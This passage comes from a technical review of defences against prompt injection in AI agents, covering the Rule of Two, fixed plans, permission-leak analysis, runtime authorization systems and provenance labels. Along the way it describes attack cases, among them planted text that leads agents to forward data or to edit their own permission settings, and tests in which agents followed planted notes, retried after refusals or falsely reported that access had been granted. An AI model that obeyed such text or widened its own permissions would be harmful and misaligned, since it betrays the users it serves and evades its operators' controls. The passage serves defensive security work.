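An agent that needs all three in a single session, without clearing its context window, should not operate autonomously. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the planted text never reaches the model. Without B, it works in a test environment that contains no sensitive data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

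Property C is broader than Willison's third capability. A coding agent with no network access lacks that capability, but it has property C if it can edit files, because it can then change state. The Rule of Two allows an agent to combine A and C as long as it has no sensitive access (B). But if the agent can change its own settings or connections, planted text may lead it to grant itself B. The rule therefore needs a further condition, that the agent cannot alter whatever prevents it from having the missing property. Meta's own example of such an agent, a web research assistant, partly meets this condition because it runs in a restrictive sandbox without any saved logins.

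Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule addresses the most serious consequences of injection. Lesser ones, such as false information in an answer, require other defenses.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has little or no influence over its actions. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. The plan-then-execute pattern is more permissive. It lets the model read results but not change its choice of actions because of them. Their example is an assistant with access to a user's mail and calendar:

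1. The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.
2. Before reading any calendar entry, the model writes a plan with two calls. The assistant will read today's calendar and then send an e-mail to John Doe's address, with the body still blank.
3. The harness makes the first call. Suppose one of today's entries is a stranger's invitation, with instructions to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address.
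4. The model reads the entries and writes the body. Even if it follows the stranger's instructions completely, the only call left in the plan is the e-mail to John Doe, so the harness will not search the mailbox or write to anyone else.
5. The harness sends the e-mail.

The plan works like a short list of permissions for one task, made before any attacker could influence it. The attacker can still change the contents of a planned call, and in this example could put anything into the message John Doe receives. If the task is to answer an e-mail from the attacker, hidden instructions could make the assistant search for extra information and conceal it in the reply.

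How much a plan protects also depends on how narrow its calls are. An assistant that commits to two ordinary file commands, one to find files and one to move them, could still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, if a plan includes "edit a file" but leaves the choice of file until after the agent has read a stranger's notes, the agent could edit its own settings and change its permissions.

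Other patterns reduce this remaining influence. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and its answers reach the privileged model only as named variables with hidden contents. Code-then-execute, which the research system CaMeL uses, goes further by having the model write the whole plan as a program.

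### Whether a right can ever leak

All these methods assume that the designer knows the agent's permissions for as long as it runs. Research on operating systems examined that assumption half a century ago. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in operating systems*, model permissions as a matrix. Each row is a party that acts, each column is an object it can act on (including other parties), and each cell lists the rights that the party has over the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights or by creating or removing parties or objects. The *safety problem* is whether a given party can ever acquire a given right to a given object.

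In this example, two agents share a project. Reader reads web pages, and Builder writes and runs code. The columns are the two agents and one settings file. The right *run* in an agent's own column means that the agent may run commands without asking.

| | Reader | Builder | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | none | none | read |
| **Builder** | none | run | read, write |

Suppose the software allows two commands, where M[x, y] is the cell in row x and column y:

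- share(x, y): if *write* is in M[x, Settings], add *write* to M[y, Settings].
- reload(x): if *write* is in M[x, Settings], add *run* to M[x, x].

With *share*, an agent that can write the settings file gives another agent access to it. With *reload*, an agent that can write the file gives itself permission to run commands. The permission takes effect when the harness rereads the file.

Reader's row only lets it read one file, but the *run* right can leak to it in two steps. Builder can execute share(Builder, Reader), which gives Reader *write* on the settings file. Reader can then execute reload(Reader), which gives it *run*. The analysis treats every command whose condition holds as possible, so it already assumes that every injection succeeds.

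If an administrator takes over the settings file and removes *write* from Builder's cell, no cell in that column has *write* any more. Both commands require *write* somewhere in the column, so neither can execute. The matrix therefore never changes, and no sequence of commands can give Reader *run*.

A program can also check the original example easily. The example has six cells and three rights, so it can hold at most 18 entries. The two commands only add rights, and the program can apply them until nothing new appears.

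If commands can create new parties and objects, the matrix can grow without limit. Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then decide the safety problem in general, even "under surprisingly weak assumptions". Their proof uses the matrix to simulate an arbitrary computer program, with the right leaking exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that always decided safety correctly would therefore also solve the halting problem.

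With restrictions, the safety problem becomes decidable but can remain hard. One much-studied restriction limits each command to a single basic operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected the original proof for that case, which had wrongly treated such systems as if rights only accumulated. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, study a modern access-control standard with a limited supply of possible users and resources. They show that the problem is coNP-complete there, so no known method is fast in every case. Sensible security rules can also make a system harder to analyze. Mutually exclusive roles, such as a rule that nobody may both prepare and authorize paychecks, brought their own algorithm close to its slowest performance.

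The *take-grant model* avoids the difficulty by allowing fewer kinds of change. It represents parties and objects as points connected by arrows, each labeled with rights. A party with the right *take* over another point can copy that point's rights, and a party with *grant* can pass on rights that it holds. Parties can also create new points and remove rights. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on these theorems, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives such an algorithm. It works even if parties can create any number of new objects, because the answer depends largely on whether a chain of *take* and *grant* arrows links one party to another. However, a party with *grant* can pass on every right it holds, so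 the model cannot let Builder share *read* on the settings file while preventing it from sharing *write*.

The undecidability result means that no single checker can give a correct answer for every permission system, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular agent. An agent with fixed tools and settings, and no way to create other agents, has a finite number of permission states, and a short argument like the one above may cover them all. Agents that start subagents and connect to new tools as they run are closer to the undecidable case.

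Even there, a program can search for leaks. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristic methods that rely on the problem being semi-decidable, which means that a search can confirm a leak by finding it, but a search that finds nothing may not have run for long enough. Judging by take-grant, designers would do better to choose rules for changing permissions that are simple enough to analyze. The matrix also contains only recorded rights, so it would not show that an approved test script behaves differently after someone edits a file.

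### Keeping the permission state closed

A limit fixed in advance holds only if neither the agent nor anything the agent can influence can loosen it, as the attacks on settings files showed.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, state the condition exactly. Let M(P) be the set of actions that policy P denies, and let P₀ be the policy at the start. The operator's restrictions survive if and only if

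M(P) ⊇ M(P₀) for every policy P that can arise during the run.

Anything denied at the start must still be denied in every later state. If the harness does not record who wrote each rule, the only safe approach is to refuse every change that would allow something currently denied. If no single change does this, no sequence of changes can either, so the harness only has to compare the policy before and after each proposed change, which is much easier than forecasting all sequences. However, when rules contain more than one kind of wildcard, deciding whether the remaining rules cover a deleted one is coNP-hard, so a harness may have to refuse some harmless deletions.

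Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code did not meet the condition. It lets plugins and remote services answer permission prompts on the user's behalf, and an answer could also remove one of the user's prohibitions. The vendor's strict sandbox didn't help, because it derived its limits from the same rules. Rules in the administrator's managed settings stayed in force, since no answer can change them. The study shows that a sandbox's limits can change if the settings it reads can change. Its attacker was a service that answers prompts, not planted text, so the study doesn't measure how often an injection would succeed. Across thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems, the condition correctly predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive. The team recorded its predictions for four of the systems before running them.

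Agents that create other agents can break the condition in another way. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) propose always keeping a subagent's access within limits that the designer has fixed for its role. The number of subagents then doesn't matter, because each one falls under an existing limit. They tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and found that it did not restrict subagents' access to resources in this way. Subagents could also inherit malicious instructions from their parent's memory. The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework is the cause.

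### Tools that arrive mid-session

An agent can also exceed its limits without any attack on its settings. Suppose a session starts with an assistant that reads web pages and private files but cannot send anything out or change anything. It has properties A and B, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. Halfway through, the user connects a chat service to share a summary, and nobody reassesses the worst case. The agent now has all three properties, and any planted text it read earlier is still in its context.

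Willison thinks this is likely to happen often, because MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Each maker can secure its own tool but not the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, access private repositories and create publicly visible code changes. A tool can also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. Its guide recommends blocking new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them, and testing tools together as well as separately.

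### Work that a safe bound excludes

The most practical objection is that the safe version of an agent may not be able to do its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

Their ten case studies suggest that a fixed plan makes an agent less useful the more its next step must depend on what it has just read. An e-mail and calendar assistant would lose little in most uses, because a stranger's message should rarely decide which actions it takes. A database agent loses more, because a model that cannot see a query's results cannot judge whether they answer the question and try a different query if they don't.

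Coding agents fare worst under fixed limits. In the safest design the paper offers, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with limits even on the length of their names. The coding agent sees only this description, without explanations or examples, yet developers often use such an agent to read unfamiliar code and decide what to do next. These judgments are based on reasoning about designs rather than measurements of completed tasks, but they appear in a paper that favors the approach. Meta similarly concedes that some sought-after uses, such as agents working unattended in the background, will be difficult to fit into its rule.

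### New sessions, separate agents and a final human step

Defenders of fixed limits would treat any change of configuration, such as a tool added mid-session, as the start of a new session. The harness would stop, compute the worst case for the new set of tools, and continue with an empty context. This removes planted text from the conversation, but the text can survive in the agent's memory or in files that the new session reads. The harness also has to recompute the worst case at each restart, or it may load settings that an attacker has altered. Meta allows some changes within a session if they break the chain of attack. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

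Developers can also split the work among several agents so that no single agent has all the dangerous properties. This works well if the agents can exchange only very limited information. To collect invoices, for example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose giving each file to an isolated model that can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Another model then e-mails the matching files to the accounting department. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice.

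If the agents exchange free text, separating them may achieve little. In Google's repository, the triage agent had few permissions, but its comment could start an agent with many more. Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. The designer therefore has to compute the worst case for all the connected agents together, as in the matrix, where the leak did not appear in Reader's own row.

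If a task needs every property at once, the remaining option is to have a person approve the last step. Meta accepts this option but warns that users may confirm without looking. With human approval, the agent's limits depend partly on a decision someone makes about a particular action while the agent is running.

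## The case for authorizing every action when it runs

A person who approves an agent's last step judges a single action and can see its details. Advocates of *runtime authorization* want a similar decision about every action when the agent attempts it. Software outside the model would make most of these decisions, and a person would make only the doubtful ones.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a credential issued at the start of a task doesn't establish whether a later action is authorized. In their example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a spending limit of $1,500. A few minutes later, the agent asks a payment service to charge $847 to the user's card. The agent's credential would work equally well for a different amount or destination. Whether this charge is authorized depends on the price, the flight, the owner of the card and whether the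 user has since cancelled the trip, and nobody knew all of this when the agent received its credential.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of *complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by treating each tool call as an access. They criticize three common substitutes. A user who approves access to a whole account before the work begins doesn't know which calls will follow. Removing some tools from an agent's list doesn't restrict the arguments it can pass to the others. Reviewing a log afterwards is too late to prevent a payment.

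Some rules also depend on what has already happened in the session. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public GitHub projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests, and over 40% had nested conditions. A fixed list of allowed tools can't express such rules, and the instruction files don't enforce them because they only instruct the model.

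### One call from request to log entry

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies how a check on every call should work. In one of his examples, a user asks an assistant to summarize third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The assistant queries the customer database, which returns personal data, and then requests an e-mail to an address at a partner company. Suppose that planted text in a customer record led it to do this. The request then goes through five steps:

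1. The checking software intercepts the request and holds it, so the mail server has not received anything yet.
2. The software collects the facts. These are the tool and its arguments, the user and service account behind the request, the user's original words, the earlier actions in the session and the sensitivity of the data they returned.
3. It compares the request and these facts with the policy. Each rule has a priority, which decides the outcome if two matching rules disagree.
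4. It passes the request to the mail server or refuses it. If the call goes ahead, the software adds the output to the session history for later checks.
5. It writes a signed record of the request, the facts, the rule that applied, the decision and the outcome. An auditor can use the signature to detect tampering.

A simplified version of Errico's rule for this situation is:

```
IF   the tool is e-mail
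AND  the recipient is outside the company
AND  the session has already returned personal data
THEN deny
```

Suppose the assistant first tries to e-mail the head of sales. The recipient works for the company, so the rule doesn't apply, and the e-mail goes out unless another rule forbids it. The assistant then tries to e-mail the partner. All three conditions hold, so the software blocks the e-mail. It doesn't have to recognize the planted text or work out why the model chose that address.

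If the assistant had written to the partner before querying the database, the third condition would not have been met and the e-mail would have gone out. The assistant's effective permissions shrank when the database returned personal data, although nobody edited a setting. With this kind of policy, a change in permissions during a session can be part of the defense.

However, after the query, the rule blocks every e-mail to outside recipients, even one that only proposes a meeting time. It also covers only e-mail, so unless the policy has a similar rule for web requests, an attacker could have the assistant leak the data by requesting a web address that contains it.

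### AARM's five decisions

AARM is a specification, not a product. Errico wants buyers to have common criteria for such systems before each vendor defines its own. He reports no tests of an implementation, so AARM is evidence of what a complete check would involve but not of how well one would work.

The specification requires five possible decisions:

- *Allow*: the call runs unchanged.
- *Deny*: the call has no effect on the target system.
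- *Modify*: the call runs with different arguments. For example, the software might remove an outside address from a list of recipients.
- *Step up*: the call waits for a person's approval.
- *Defer*: the call waits because the software lacks the facts for a confident decision.

Errico's example of a deferral is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. This could be legitimate, but the session contains too little information to tell. The software must defer a call if a rule depends on a fact that is not yet in the session, or if two rules of equal priority conflict. Any call that depends on the output of a deferred call must also wait, while independent calls should continue. If nobody resolves the question in time, the software denies the call by default. It must also start denying calls once too many are waiting.

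The policy can treat the same action differently in different sessions, but it always forbids some actions, such as deleting a production database or disabling security controls. It normally allows others but denies them when they don't fit the user's request, as with the e-mail to the partner. It denies a third group by default but can allow them if the context supports it. For example, an agent normally can't delete records, but it can if the user asked it to clean up their test data.

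This last group needs care because here the context loosens a limit. In an indirect injection, the attacker cannot write the user's request but can write some of the tool output that AARM also stores as context. If an implementation accepts tool output as evidence that a deletion is legitimate, the attacker can plant that evidence. The exception is safe only if the evidence comes from the user or another source that the attacker cannot influence.

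AARM also recommends, but doesn't require, a measure of how far the agent has moved from its task. A program converts the original request r₀ and the current action aₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ)).

The distance is small if the two are similar in meaning. A large distance can trigger a deferral or a request for approval. Errico gives no general threshold and recommends that each organization calibrate its own with sequences known to be harmless or malicious.

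### Progent's rules and how they change

Shi, He and colleagues designed a simpler check in *Progent* (2025). A Progent policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments. For a banking assistant, a rule could allow payments only to listed accounts and below a set amount. The rules follow a fixed format derived from JSON Schema, a common way to describe which values structured data may contain, so ordinary code can evaluate each call without consulting a model. A rule can also specify what happens when Progent blocks a call.

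Developers can add Progent by wrapping each tool in checking code, inserting the checks into an agent framework or running a proxy between the agent and the model. They can write the policy by hand or have a language model draft one for each user request. The drafted policy should allow only what the task needs. When a tool call returns a result, the model checks whether the restrictions might need to change and, if so, updates the policy.

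Policy updates are useful because the user's request often lacks necessary details. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill in a file, the assistant learns the recipient only by reading the file. A strict policy written before then would block the payment.

But an attacker may have written the file, and its text could try to persuade the model that the task requires payments to the attacker's account. If the model adds that account to the policy, Progent's deterministic check will allow the payments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticizes these updates for depending on prompt engineering, and recommends that a separate model evaluate each one in isolation from the agent. This would keep the agent's possibly compromised conversation out of the decision, but the separate model would still need some information about the file to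 judge whether the new recipient is legitimate.

The condition that Fei and colleagues proposed for settings files suggests a stricter solution, in which the software rejects every update that would allow something currently denied. Planted text could then never widen the policy, but the assistant also couldn't add the recipient of a genuine bill without the user's confirmation.

Handwritten policies avoid this problem but can contain mistakes. Progent provides a type checker and a tool that finds rules with overlapping conditions. These can reveal badly formed or conflicting rules, but a rule can pass both checks and still allow more than its author intended.

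### AgentCap's single-use tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The agent requests a new token for each action instead of keeping one credential for the whole session. A policy engine decides whether to issue each token and signs the ones it issues. A separate gateway in front of the tool verifies the signature, the agent's identity, the action and the remaining budget before forwarding the call.

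Their sample policy for a banking agent shows how narrow a token can be. A token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To get it, the agent must meet seven conditions:

- The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behavior.
- The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- The payment's recipient has support from a trusted source.
- The agent declares an accepted purpose, such as paying a bill.
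- The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
- The agent already holds a valid token for reading the account balance in the same session.
- The new token would not create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

The model supplies the purpose, so an agent under an attacker's influence can falsely list it as paying a bill. The recipient condition gives stronger protection because the engine refuses the token if the account number appears only in an untrusted document. The payment can go ahead if the user also gave that number in the request.

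The trust score makes an agent's permissions depend on its recent behavior. An agent starts with a score t of 0.8. A normal outcome raises t to t + 0.01(1 − t), and an anomalous one lowers it to 0.7t. Refused requests count as anomalies. Three anomalies in a row reduce the starting score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and goes into the sandbox after the third.

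With these default values, a single refusal lowers the agent's score below the 0.8 that the sample payment rule requires. The formula implies that the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to recover. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment might therefore still block the user's own payments by provoking one refusal. A legitimate request went through in all 23 configurations that Suresh and Gao tested, but this doesn't rule out the problem for a rule whose threshold equals the starting score.

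AgentCap also limits what one agent can pass on to another. If a parent agent has a token for action a on resource r, with call budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d, a child agent's token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The child can do the same thing to the same resource, but no more often and no later than its parent, and each further delegation reduces how many more levels of delegation can follow. A message between agents carries no authority by itself. In Google's repository, by contrast, a comment from the triage agent was enough to start an agent that could run shell commands. Under AgentCap, that second agent would still have needed its own token for each command. How much this helped would have depended on the policy, because an agent that reads an attacker's message can misuse its own permissions.

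### FAVA's permission graph

FAVA represents the session as a graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and outside recipients, and the edges record which data or conditions each node depends on. A label such as "secret" spreads along these edges from a file to whatever the agent derives from it. Before each action with an effect, FAVA checks the graph against the policy using a constraint solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. For example, to keep secrets from leaving over the network, the policy forbids any node v from satisfying both H[v, secret], which means that secret data has reached v, and A[v, net:send], which means that v may send data. If a request would make both true, FAVA blocks it and reports the path that the secret took. The solver's results are reliable only if the graph is accurate, and a language model extracts the initial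 facts and restrictions from the task description. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of FAVA's errors to missing or incorrect labels from this step. They also designed FAVA to block cases that remain ambiguous, and it allowed only 57.7% of harmless cases in their tests.

### Where the check runs

An *enforcement point* is a place in the system where software can still stop an action. Errico compares four architectures, Surapani and colleagues compare six placements, and both find the same trade-off. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and often little about why the agent made the request.

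| Enforcement point | Information available | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The request, conversation and memory | Tool calls through code that doesn't invoke the check |
| Gateway to tool servers | Tools, arguments and earlier calls through the gateway | Direct web requests, shell commands and local file access |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Misuse of a permitted connection, such as an e-mail to the wrong person |
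| Vendor's service, for a hosted agent | Whatever the vendor passes to the customer's policy | Calls for which the vendor provides no check |
| Service that receives the request | The account, operation and resource | An equivalent action at a service without the check |

Errico considers an operating-system check insufficient by itself and recommends it as a second layer below a check with more context. It can block a forbidden file or network address, but it can't determine whether an e-mail fits the user's task, because it only receives low-level requests to open a file or connect to a server. Surapani and colleagues also recommend several layers, including a final check by the service that carries out the operation.

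The timing of the check matters as much as its location. Errico requires a decision on each action before it has any effect. In Cursor and Kiro, a new tool server could start before the developer answered the approval prompt, or even after the developer refused, so the prompt didn't control whether the server started.

A check can also cover the wrong actions. GitHub Copilot checked terminal commands but not edits to its own settings file. Under complete mediation, it would have checked those edits too, using a rule that treated the file as part of the permission state.

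### The browser agent and the gate at the service

In his June 2026 browser-agent tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, Hossen also compared a prompt instruction with a check at the service. Without a defense, 73 attacks succeeded. Of these, 53 granted access and 20 registered a webhook, an automatic feed of the account's billing events. In the webhook scenario, the user had asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the planted note supplied the webhook's address.

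Hossen first added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt saying that only the user's task could authorize access and that text on web pages was untrusted. The agent still granted access in 7 of 10 attack runs (95% confidence interval about 35% to 93%). On another version of the pages, which labeled the parties' roles and used the usual wording of consent screens, the same instruction reduced successful attacks to 1 in 10 runs. A developer who tested only those pages would have greatly overestimated the protection.

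He then moved the check to the service. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list of the exact grants (program and account) or webhook addresses that the user's task authorizes. Text on a web page can therefore change the agent's request but not the list. The service completes a request only if it matches the list. If the user asked only for a summary, the list is empty.

In all 70 attack runs with this gate, the agent still followed the planted note and sent the request. Some agents tried again after a refusal, so the service received 103 requests, and it rejected them all. In another 73 runs, the user had explicitly asked for the grant or webhook, and the action succeeded each time, so the service wasn't simply rejecting everything.

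The list has to specify more than the program. In one test, the user authorized access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the request for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused it each time. A list that named only the program would have allowed these requests. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and submitted nothing in all eight runs.

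The planted text could still influence the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked access-grant runs, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step. A user who followed this advice would approve the request themselves, and a check on the agent's requests would not stop them. In two other runs, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user instead of through the agent's summary.

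The study has several limits. Hossen ran the services on his own computer, and they issued no real access tokens. He did only five to ten attack runs in each of many test conditions and used one planted note per scenario. Notes with less direct wording succeeded less often. On the labeled pages, a note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with the older GPT-5.4. The gate's success depends less on the wording because it rejects any request outside the list, but Hossen doesn't show how to produce a correct list for ordinary tasks.

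For some runs, Hossen wrote the list himself. For others, a small program extracted it from the user's task, but it recognized only two sentence patterns and returned an empty list for everything else. In both cases, the service took the scope of the access, meaning what the program being granted access may do with the account, from the pending request rather than from the user's task. A real attacker might be able to choose that scope. A real service would also need to know that an agent is controlling the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages cannot influence.

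### Who writes the policy

A runtime check moves the difficult judgment from the model to whoever writes the policy, who must decide which recipients, files and sequences of actions are acceptable. Much of the evidence for these systems comes from tests in which researchers wrote the policies in advance.

Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the attacks and didn't include rules against particular planted texts, so the test was fair in that respect. But a company that deploys a general assistant has no complete list of its users' future tasks to write policies from. Even in Suresh and Gao's tests, where the check enforced the policy as written, some attacks with GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't restrict an important argument or didn't mark a data field as untrusted.

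Policies can also block legitimate work by accident. Suresh and Gao built an analyzer that checks a policy before it is deployed. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another rule prohibited. They also corrected a similar error that it found in the banking policy. An analyzer can find such contradictions, but only a person who knows the business can tell whether a consistent rule is the right one.

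Asking users to be precise reduces the work for administrators. With Hossen's gate, a user who wants a webhook has to provide its address. If the user only asks the agent to complete the pending setup tasks, the list of allowed addresses is empty, and the service rejects legitimate registrations as well as malicious ones. Every webhook address in his test guides belonged to the attacker, so his results don't show how often the gate would block legitimate work.

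Progent and FAVA use a language model to turn vague requests into rules, but the check then depends on a model. Surapani and colleagues identify a similar problem with rules about the purpose of an action or the sensitivity of data. If the system has no independent source for these facts, it either refuses too many actions or relies on information from the model it is supposed to control.

Sending every doubtful case to a person brings back the risk that people approve without reading. Surapani and colleagues recommend asking for approval only at important decisions and showing the operation, its arguments, the sources that influenced it, and alternatives such as a narrower approval. This helps the person judge the action, but they still need to understand it.

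### Effects that bypass the check

The designs guarantee protection only for actions that pass through the check. FAVA's formal proof assumes that every relevant effect passes through its gateway, and AgentCap assumes that an attacker cannot bypass its tool interface. These assumptions are hard to meet with coding agents. When an agent runs an approved test script that it has edited, the check covers that one call, but the script may then open network connections or start other programs without another tool call. Limiting those effects requires a sandbox below the tool check.

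Some harmful effects involve no tool call. An agent can give the user false information or advise them to approve an attacker's request, as in Hossen's tests. Suresh and Gao say that AgentCap cannot prevent attacks that aim only at a text response.

Harm can also build up across calls that are each acceptable on their own. Checking the session history helps if a rule describes the dangerous combination, such as reading personal data and then writing to an outsider. Limits on total use are harder to enforce. AgentCap's sample payment token allows one call, but the payment rule doesn't limit how many tokens an agent may request in succession. In their review, Surapani and colleagues found no type of mechanism that fully enforces a cumulative limit suited to the user's task.

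Official standards don't yet close these gaps. As of August 2026, Surapani and colleagues found no standard that ensures every call in every agent framework passes through an independent check. They list a 2026 concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, as relevant to audit records but not to runtime enforcement. The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it. But the rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the tool server, and don't determine whether a call serves the user's task.

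The policy also needs protection, because a runtime check applies whatever rules are in force when the call is made. AARM assumes that the policy store and the people who write the policy are trustworthy. Even a system that checks every action therefore needs some limits that stay fixed throughout the session, including one that prevents the agent from changing the policy.

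## The case for narrowing permissions as untrusted content enters

In Errico's sales summary example, the assistant could e-mail an outside partner only until the database returned personal data. Some researchers would apply this generally, so that an agent's permissions always depend on what it has read. Permissions then change by a fixed rule as content arrives, and they can only narrow. The wording of a planted instruction has no effect, because the rule depends only on where the text came from.

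Surapani and colleagues describe two records that software has to combine at each tool call. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and in a well-designed system that authority shrinks with each delegation. The provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. An e-mail inbox belongs in both graphs, because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers can write to it.

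### Labels and how they combine

This view is based on *information-flow control*, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. Software attaches a *provenance label* to each piece of data, recording its source and trust level. When a program derives new data from old, it computes the new label from the old ones.

Labels can protect integrity, so that untrusted data doesn't control important actions, or confidentiality, so that private data doesn't reach the wrong people. As *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) explains, Biba's 1977 integrity model forbids a program to read information of lower integrity than its own, so an e-mail assistant could never open a stranger's message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder rule, under which the agent may read the message but the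 harness then treats its next steps as less trustworthy.

Their simplest integrity labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels, and the result is U if either part is U:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

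Let ℓ be the label of the agent's context, meaning everything in the model's input. After each tool result r, the harness updates it:

ℓ_new = ℓ_old ⊔ label(r).

Each tool f has a requirement π_f, which is the most restrictive label it accepts, and each of its arguments can have a requirement πᵢ as well. The expression x ⊑ y means that x is no more restrictive than y, so T ⊑ U. The harness allows the call f(a₁, …, aₙ) only if

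ℓ ⊑ π_f and label(aᵢ) ⊑ πᵢ for every argument aᵢ.

*APPA* (2026), a later system, updates both kinds of label in one step: (R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the trust level.

The update can make the context label more restrictive but never less, so once the context fails a tool's requirement, it fails for the rest of the session. The rule meets the condition that Fei and colleagues set for policies because the harness continues to deny anything it denies at the start.

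Costa and colleagues consider two policies fundamental. The first allows a consequential action only if both the context and the arguments are trusted. The second allows a tool to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. The second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, since planted text can still make the agent message a permitted reader, but it limits the damage. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues let a tool send data if either policy holds. They assume that the disclosure is intentional if no untrusted text has reached the planner.

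These guarantees depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an e-mail from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls labeling an open problem that will probably fall to developers, and notes that a carelessly designed tool can remove a label. For example, if an agent may send private data to its own user, and another tool returns sent messages labeled as public, the agent can remove the private label by sending the data and reading it back.

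### Ten tools and one e-mail from a stranger

Suppose an office assistant has ten tools, four of which have effects outside the conversation. The user asks it to summarize an e-mail from a new supplier and send the summary to the user's manager. At the start, the context contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions, so its label is T. The e-mail comes from a stranger, so its label is U. When the assistant reads it, the context label becomes T ⊔ U = U.

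| Tools | Accepted context | Before the e-mail (T) | After the e-mail (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail, read a message, read the calendar, look up a contact, open a file, calculate | T or U | All six allowed | All six allowed |
| Send an e-mail, send an invitation, share a file, make a payment | T only | All four allowed | All four blocked |

The assistant now has six of its ten tools, although nobody has edited its settings. It would have lost the other four even if the e-mail had been harmless. Reading something trustworthy afterwards doesn't restore them, because U ⊔ T is still U. A new session with an empty context would start with all ten again, but this is safe only if any notes and files the assistant saved keep their labels.

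The developer has to choose carefully which tools belong in the lower row. Even a tool that appears only to read web pages can send private data to an outsider in the address it requests, as in EchoLeak.

Changing a setting should also be blocked once an agent's context is labeled U (untrusted). A coding agent that had read a stranger's project notes could then no longer edit its own permission rules. However, the harness would have to recognize every file that affects permissions, which proved difficult with Kiro. Labels also don't pass automatically between products. If a stranger's text leads Copilot to write to Claude Code's configuration, Claude Code receives no label marking the file as untrusted.

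### Label creep

The assistant in the example can no longer send the summary to the manager, so the rule has blocked the user's own task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the established term *label creep* for this spread of labels from marked data to everything derived from it.

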